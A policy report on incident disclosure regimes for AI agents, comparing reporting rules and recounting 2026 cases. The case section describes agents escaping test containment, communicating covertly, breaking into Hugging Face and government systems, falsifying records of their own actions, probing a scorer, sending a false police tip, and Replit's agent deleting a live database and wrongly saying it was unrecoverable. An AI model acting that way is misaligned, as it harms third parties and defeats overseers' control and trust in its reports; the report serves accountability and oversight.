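# Designing incident disclosure regimes for deployed AI agents

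## What a disclosure regime for AI agent incidents has to decide

An incident disclosure regime is a set of rules for who must or may report a failure, to whom and how soon, and how much the public learns. Its purpose is to get the information to people who can act on it. Aviation, medicine and data security have had such regimes for decades. AI has a few recent laws, some volunteer databases and the incidents that companies choose to announce.

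Incident disclosure has become more urgent because companies now sell AI systems that can act. A chatbot usually causes harm when a person follows a bad answer, but an agent with a login and a payment card can cause harm directly. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already got into outside systems without permission.

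### Agents, incidents and near misses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or accounts, with little human direction at each step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI's emphasizes that the system works independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, emphasizes perceiving and acting on an environment with some autonomy.

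A disclosure law needs to define agents by criteria an official can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came close in selecting 30 widely used products to document. Each product had to accept a high-level goal, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions across different tasks. The last condition suits an index better than a law, because an agent that does only one task can still cause harm, for example by sending money to the wrong bank account.

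An incident is an event in which an AI agent caused harm or crossed a limit set on it. A near miss is an event in which an agent could have caused harm but did not.

In a hypothetical case, a woman uses a budgeting app whose agent can read her email and operate her bank account. She asks it to cancel the subscriptions she no longer uses. The agent cancels two streaming services, a gym membership, and a €900 standing order that pays for her father's care home. The app company requires the agent to ask before touching any payment above €200, but it didn't ask. This is an incident both because it caused harm and because the agent broke a limit. If the agent had asked, and she had noticed the care home's name just before approving, it would have been a near miss. The agent would have stayed within its limit and the payment would have continued, but the product would still have the same fault.

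Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, puts near misses under "AI hazards" and reserves "incident" for actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps that distinction in a template meant for both compulsory and voluntary schemes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for near misses as well as harmful events, as safety scientists often do. Most policy definitions follow the OECD in requiring actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

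Four parties could have noticed the mistaken cancellation, but each sees only part of what happened. The model's developer may see text pass through its servers, but the care home appears there only as a payee's name. The app company holds the agent's log, in which the cancellation looks like a success. The woman sees her bank statement, perhaps three weeks later, and may blame the bank or herself. The care home sees a missing payment and has no reason to suspect that software caused it.

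Real products have similar gaps. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 12 gave users no monitoring of the agent's activity, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they were dealing with an AI. When a business builds its own agent on another company's platform, the platform company cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Automated alarms fill only part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those services had professional operations teams, so there is little reason to expect better detection from an agent managing a household's finances.

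### Seven choices

Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave out difficult design questions. Wei and Heim coded 30 papers on the subject and found that 21 did not discuss whether the scheme would protect the reporter's identity, 18 did not address whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not say what would happen after a report came in. Any working regime settles these questions, even if only by default.

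1. Who reports? The candidates are the developer, the deploying company, their employees, the user and the affected outsider. Since each knows something different, one door is rarely enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.
2. Which events? The reporting threshold is the definition of severity or type that decides whether an event must be reported. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm, so a threshold set at actual harm would have shut out four in five. With no threshold at all, the recipient drowns in product complaints.
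3. To whom? A regulator can punish, which is a good reason to have one and a good reason for a company to tell it nothing. Users, for their part, seldom think of the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public agency.
4. By when? The reporting deadline runs from a stated moment such as discovery, and the AI laws that Sidhu and colleagues review allow between 24 hours and 15 days. For severe incidents Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice that the company can amend later, so that the warning need not wait for the explanation.
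5. With what protection? Under confidential reporting the recipient knows who reported but may not reveal it. De-identification goes further and removes details that show who reported, or which organisation was involved, before anyone shares the report. A safe harbour shields people who report in time and in good faith from some penalties or legal uses of what they wrote.
6. What is published? The options run from nothing, through statistics and de-identified summaries, to the full report with the company's name on it. Publication warns other users of the budgeting app. If the fault is one that a thief could exploit, it informs the thief as well.
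7. Who investigates? It can be the company itself, the regulator, or a separate body with no power to fine anyone. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency for significant AI incidents in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, pointing to the boards that look for root causes after transport accidents.

These choices affect one another. A scheme designed for learning treats reporters leniently to encourage candour, while one designed for accountability has to identify and penalise those responsible. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine American safety-critical industries, conclude that a single system rarely serves both aims, and that a country pursuing both may need several systems in parallel.

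*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on a checklist of five features: an official reporting channel, a legal obligation, explicit coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published official records of specific incidents since 2024. Only the published records would show whether a regime operates in practice.

### Three older regimes

Breach notification laws require organisations that hold personal data to tell the people affected when it is exposed. Some also require them to tell a regulator, which in many American states is the attorney general. The laws are meant partly to let people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card whose number was stolen, and partly to make carelessness embarrassing. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other state has since passed one.

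Confidential aviation reporting works almost the other way round. The best-known example, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), collects accounts of unsafe events and hazardous situations in American aviation to find weaknesses before they cause a crash. The reports come from individual pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence. When the system began in 1976, the FAA accepted that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. ASRS offers reporters limited immunity and has received more than two million reports since it began.

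Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on sale. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, so regulators collect reports of suspected harms from ordinary use. Manufacturers must report these, and doctors, pharmacists and patients can do so voluntarily. In the United States, reports go to the Food and Drug Administration, whose MedWatch system has different forms for different reporters. Reporters don't have to prove that the drug caused the harm. Analysts search the reports for a safety signal, a pattern suggesting a hazard that needs investigation. Pharmacovigilance is perhaps the closest of the three to the care home's position, where someone has noticed a harm and can only guess at the cause.

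### Duty and protection are separate

Whether reporting is mandatory is a separate decision from who can read the reports. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to report defined events, backed by penalties, and voluntary reporting is reporting that no law requires. Either kind can be confidential or public, though people often assume that voluntary schemes are confidential and mandatory ones name those responsible. All four basic combinations are in use somewhere.

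| | Confidential | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | European Union reporting of civil aviation occurrences | American breach notification laws |
| Voluntary | ASRS | AI Incident Database |

The European aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014, combines mandatory reporting with confidentiality, the combination that AI debates most often overlook. It requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed kinds of occurrence, and it bars national authorities from recording their names in the occurrence database. Breach notification laws also make reporting mandatory, but notifying thousands of customers effectively makes the breach public. ASRS is voluntary and protects the person who reports. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, accepts submissions from anyone about alleged harms and near harms, filters them and publishes the results, usually about a company that had no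 part in the reporting.

Some schemes go beyond confidentiality and accept anonymous reports, so that even the recipient does not know who wrote them. Wei and Heim note that this can make follow-up difficult or impossible. That is a serious drawback for AI agents, because an agent incident unfolds over a long chain of tool calls and memory reads, and an investigator will nearly always have to go back to the reporter for the logs.

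### How many events arrive

Underreporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the reporting system. An event has to survive three stages to get there, and the shares multiply:

share reported = share detected × share recognised as reportable × share filed

Each share applies to the events left after the previous stage. Suppose agents cause 1,000 reportable events in a year, and people detect half of them, or 500. They recognise 40% of those, or 200, as events the regime covers, and they report half of the 200. The recipient gets 100 reports, so 90% of the reportable events go unreported.

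In the budgeting example, detection fails if the woman never reads her statement. Recognition fails if the app's support desk logs her call as a billing complaint. Filing fails if everyone understands what happened but a lawyer advises against reporting it.

The usual remedies act on different stages. A legal duty works mainly on filing, by penalising failure to report, and immunity also works on filing, by protecting those who report. Even if either raised the filed share to 1, the recipient would get 200 reports and underreporting would still be 80%, because nobody can report an incident they didn't notice. Better logging works on detection. Raising the detected share from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 180 reports with no change in the law. Logs may also help recognition by showing that software made the payment, and a clearer threshold acts on recognition too. Raising detection to 0.9 and filing to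 1 gives 360 reports.

The stages are not independent, though. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research in which firms that feared lawsuits documented less about their own failures. Suppose a harsh duty raised the filing rate from 0.5 to 0.8, but companies cautiously logged less and the detection rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The recipient would then get 96 reports, four fewer than before the law. The numbers are invented, but a legislator who looks only at filing would miss the drop in detection.

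The same arithmetic makes a count of reports hard to interpret. If the 100 reports become 200 the following year, there may have been 2,000 incidents with 10% still reported, or 1,000 with 20% reported. There may even have been 800 with 25% reported, in which case incidents fell while reports doubled. And if people used agents three times as much that year, the risk per task fell even if incidents really did double.

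*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article on the American aviation scheme, advises caution with any statistical claim based only on the number of reports. Counts of AI incidents call for at least as much caution. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so its totals partly reflect how keen its contributors are. The chart of rising AI incidents in the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues takes its overall total from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers news stories, so the rise may partly reflect editors' growing interest in AI.

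Underreporting and speed of learning are better measures for comparing regimes. Measuring underreporting requires an independent count of events, since the reports leave out the missing ones. Speed of learning is the time from an event until someone able to prevent a repeat has a lesson they can use. A reporting deadline covers only part of that time, because the clock usually starts at discovery, which may come weeks after the event, and stops when the report is submitted.

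The reports that arrive there may not be much use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate reported agent failures on current models. Five models failed to reproduce 51 of the reported claims, and 11 of those depended on a product detail that the report had left out. Reports seldom gave the model's version, its standing instructions or the tool output that came just before the harmful step. In the budgeting app's case, even a quick and honest report that an agent had cancelled the wrong payment would not let another company find out whether its own agent would do the same.

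## Case reports: how AI agent incidents came to light

The best-documented AI agent incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies' own tests. These should be the easiest incidents to report, because one company runs the agent, keeps the logs and employs people who can read them. Someone using a budgeting app, by contrast, has only a bank statement. Even so, developers sometimes took two months to notice what their agents had done, and outsiders often told the public before the developer did.

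Test conditions differ from ordinary use because developers switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in one such test can fall more than a hundredfold under the setup ChatGPT customers get. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in products, but better evidence of how long companies take to notice misbehaviour and whom they tell.

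### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder, apparently an AI agent, had compromised its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and worked out that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

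Disclosure was fast when measured from the alert, with the victim told after one day and the public after two. But OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists earlier signals. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They shut that system down, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

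People at OpenAI had therefore detected the behaviour at least three times. By OpenAI's account, however, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Each of the detected events was already an incident because the agents had crossed limits, but none had yet led a victim to complain.

The public accounts changed a good deal in the following weeks, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracks the corrections. Hugging Face's first notice left open what had happened to customers and partners. A technical reconstruction on 27 July filled in the timeline, and later edits corrected the length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. Dubach thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty for its date. That seems correct, because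 if Hugging Face had waited until it could get everything right, OpenAI would have had no public announcement to compare with its own alert.

### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

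METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries, though every case it found was small and easy to spot. Falsification matters for any disclosure regime because investigators depend on those records.

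METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions. The motive matters to other developers because guarding the answers is the remedy if agents want to steal them, but any test with impossible tasks and a guessable grading method may invite the same behaviour if agents want to fool the scorer. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

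OpenAI limited that scope to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the events in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the affair. METR therefore cannot confirm what OpenAI knew and when, and most of the dates above depend on OpenAI's own account.

METR's evidence was also incomplete within the investigation's scope. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a more broadly selected set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. No human could read it all, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making errors and could not rule out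 that some of the analysis was deceptive.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, a concern for anyone who can investigate only by invitation. They write that this affected judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their claims.

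### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its earlier training and test runs for other victims. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that it had so far found nothing else of similar severity or scale. By 12 August, its security team had recorded an almost two-month-old intrusion into an Australian government system.

OpenAI had given the agent a harmless task, researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures, and on 19 June, Australian time, it gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

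*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs how the breach was disclosed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message until a routine sweep of the inbox almost 36 hours later, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

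The email also understated the event. It described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 28 September apology, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between the email and the apology, but an official relying on the email alone would have underestimated the urgency.

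In that apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company conceded it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. It had shared preliminary findings with Hugging Face within a day. A likely reason is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to look for.

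OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies, some of it involving data that appears to have been public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

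This case has the most exact dates because the victim was a government and a senator asked for the correspondence. If the agent had entered a private company's server instead, the email might never have become public.

### One faulty test, several developers

Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, asked models in one exercise to retrieve information from a fictional company inside an environment meant to be closed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company shared its name with a real one and that the environment was mistakenly open to the internet. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Google says Gemini stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

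Irregular told reporters that the same fault had led to incidents at other developers, and that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. It said that three Claude models had accessed the systems of three real organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

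This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison. The developers used the same evaluator, had the same fault and heard about it at around the same time, so late detection cannot explain why Anthropic published within days and Google took seven or eight weeks. The comparison includes too few companies to show what does explain the difference. Anthropic may have cared more about openness, or it may have expected a leak.

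Google's reason for not publishing the episode was that it did not consider it an example of "misalignment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Gemini had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, and a Google vice-president, Heather Adkins, said that it had "acted appropriately" by stopping. Misalignment is a poor test for disclosure, even if Google's description of the model may be fair, because a company whose system an agent has entered needs to check its passwords whatever the agent believed. Anthropic's models had also mistaken real systems for a simulation, and Anthropic published anyway. Google made sure that the three companies knew, according to a statement in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), but it did not say when.

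An earlier warning might have helped others, since Gemini's intrusions were in May and at least one of Anthropic's was in June. If Gemini stopped because it realised the companies were real, the record of the run probably showed this while the faulty test was still in use. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office was repeating a question from 10 August that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed.

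Evaluators can also reveal incidents. UK government testers reported unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In a CNN report carried by KRDO (2026), Anthropic replied that the testers had worked under "deliberately permissive conditions" and that there was no evidence of escape from a secure environment.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic published another batch of incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told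 the government about the incident.

Either nobody noticed the first applications in May, or somebody did and the fix didn't work. In both cases, the lesson still hadn't reached the people running the same kind of task at the same company by August.

The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip claiming to have seen someone in the area. Anthropic detected this in late September, told the police in early October and disclosed the incident publicly on 9 October.

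The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company took two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), but it was unaware of the incident for nearly all of that time. Anthropic told the police no more than about two weeks after someone noticed.

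Whether the tip counts as an incident depends on the definition. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out sending forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and no detective followed it up, so the harm was small. A regime that covered only breaches of explicit instructions and serious harm would have missed it. Yet Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

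### Agents in customers' hands

Failures in ordinary use usually become public when a customer complains online. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin described the incident on X, where he had a large following. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

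The same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, continued as if the folder existed, and overwrote the files. Gupta published his account on GitHub, where Google's developers track bugs in the tool.

In December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud business let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of China. Customers had to learn of the agent's role from the *Financial Times*, which reported it about two months later, citing people familiar with the matter. Like Google, Amazon accepted most of the facts but disputed how the incident should be classified. It said the cause was user error, because the engineer had broader permissions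 than expected.

Lemkin and Gupta noticed the damage immediately because they were using the agents at the time and the loss was their own. Their posts reached the developer faster than news of any test incident reached the people it affected. But users can only report this quickly when they can see the damage, and it probably helped that Lemkin was well known. A little-known user whose agent cancelled a payment to a care home without any visible sign would have neither advantage.

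### Where the time went

The table below compares the five test cases with usable dates, all of which are in 2026. The Hugging Face row counts from 11 July, when the intrusion began, because the earlier signals concerned other events.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
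| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Gemini, three companies | May | late July at the latest | no date given | 18 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | no date given | no date given | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | late September | early October | 9 October |

The delays follow by subtraction. Where a source gives only a month or part of one, the figure is a range.

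| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to publication | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days | Victim |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | 96 days | Victim |
| Gemini, three companies | up to 3 months | unknown | 110–140 days | Press |
| Visa applications | unknown | unknown | 131–161 days for those in May | Developer |
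| Philadelphia tip | 65–74 days | up to about 2 weeks | 83 days | Developer |

Developers were the first to make two of the five incidents public. One of those was the police tip, and the police issued their own statement the same day. It is harder to tell when governments learned of the incidents. In three cases the affected party was itself a public body. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

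Late detection caused most of the delay in Philadelphia and about two thirds of the delay before Services Australia heard from OpenAI. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery and nothing else had changed, Services Australia would have received its email at least 26 days sooner, on about day 57 instead of day 83. The Philadelphia police would have heard perhaps a week and a half sooner, but would still have waited more than two months. In the Gemini case, late disclosure kept the public uninformed for seven or eight weeks, though the three companies may have known much earlier.

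Nearly all the late discoveries came from logs that had existed since the day of the event, so faster detection would require someone to read the logs. OpenAI's search covered billions of training and test runs, too many to read by hand, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to have made the search worth the effort. More searching therefore probably explains part of the cluster of incidents between July and October.

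### Incidents with no witness

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have discovered the intrusion on its own. Services Australia had noticed nothing by the time the email arrived 83 days later. The Philadelphia police had filed the tip as spam, and nothing published suggests that the State Department had traced the odd applications to an AI company. Most of these events would probably have remained unknown if developers had stayed silent.

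Underreporting cannot be estimated from these cases. Each one surfaced because a victim had a good security team, a developer searched its records, a reporter asked, or a customer was angry enough to post, and nobody has counted the incidents where none of these happened. Anthropic's finding of no incidents in Australian government systems is informative because Anthropic says it searched for them. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have searched.

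The cases also cannot show what would have happened under a different regime. The 72-hour calculation assumes that companies would search just as hard under a legal duty, but OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a voluntary review, and each discovery embarrassed it further. A duty to report might have forced OpenAI to start that review earlier, but it might also have given the company's lawyers a reason to limit its scope.

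## Legal texts: what current rules require and which incidents they miss

A California law on AI incident reporting had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met California's reporting threshold by the end of November, and New York and Illinois will apply essentially the same threshold from January 2027. European Union law defines incidents differently, and lawyers disagree about whether it covered the break-in.

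### The rules side by side

California's law came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same cut-offs.

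The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply with Article 55.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
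|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Model providers that signed |
| Threshold | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
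| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | National authorities | EU AI Office |
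| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials have confidentiality duties | Officials have confidentiality duties | As for Article 55 |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | None required | None required | None required |
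| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No private right of action | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No penalty of its own |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Published July 2025 |

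The state deadlines all start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't address late detection. But they differ in how much the company must know. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Illinois uses the same test. The reasonable-belief test gives a company less room to delay reporting by leaving its internal investigation unfinished, which is roughly what OpenAI apologised for in Australia.

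The reporting sections do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, on-call staff handled an alert about escaped agents two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what was happening. Under a 72-hour rule, whether the period began with the staff's knowledge or the leaders' would matter more than the number of hours.

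### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
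- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

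Under this wording, a developer that loses control of an agent must report the incident even if the only harm is one person's broken finger. The developer need not report an agent's theft of $900 million if nobody is hurt, unless the agent also deceived the developer. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. The 24-hour duty covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so a model that nearly causes a death but does nothing on the list triggers neither deadline.

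### The European definition

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition has no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar threshold, so it covers much more than the state laws do. But it requires actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so it leaves out near misses.

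The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, which has drawn complaints from industry. One term that matters for agents is "serious harm to property", which clearly covers a burnt-down warehouse, but it is much less clear whether it covers a copied database or stolen passwords.

Article 73 requires companies to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and other serious incidents within 15. But companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

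Article 55 already applies, but it has no fixed deadline. It requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. Companies that sign the code of practice promise a first report within two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category fits the agent incidents of 2026 better than anything in the Act itself. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined to.

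### Washington's guidance on control incidents

No US federal law deals specifically with incidents at AI developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also exposed personal data, harmed consumers, affected investors or triggered industry-specific rules. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But an agent's intrusion into three small companies is unlikely to be material to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

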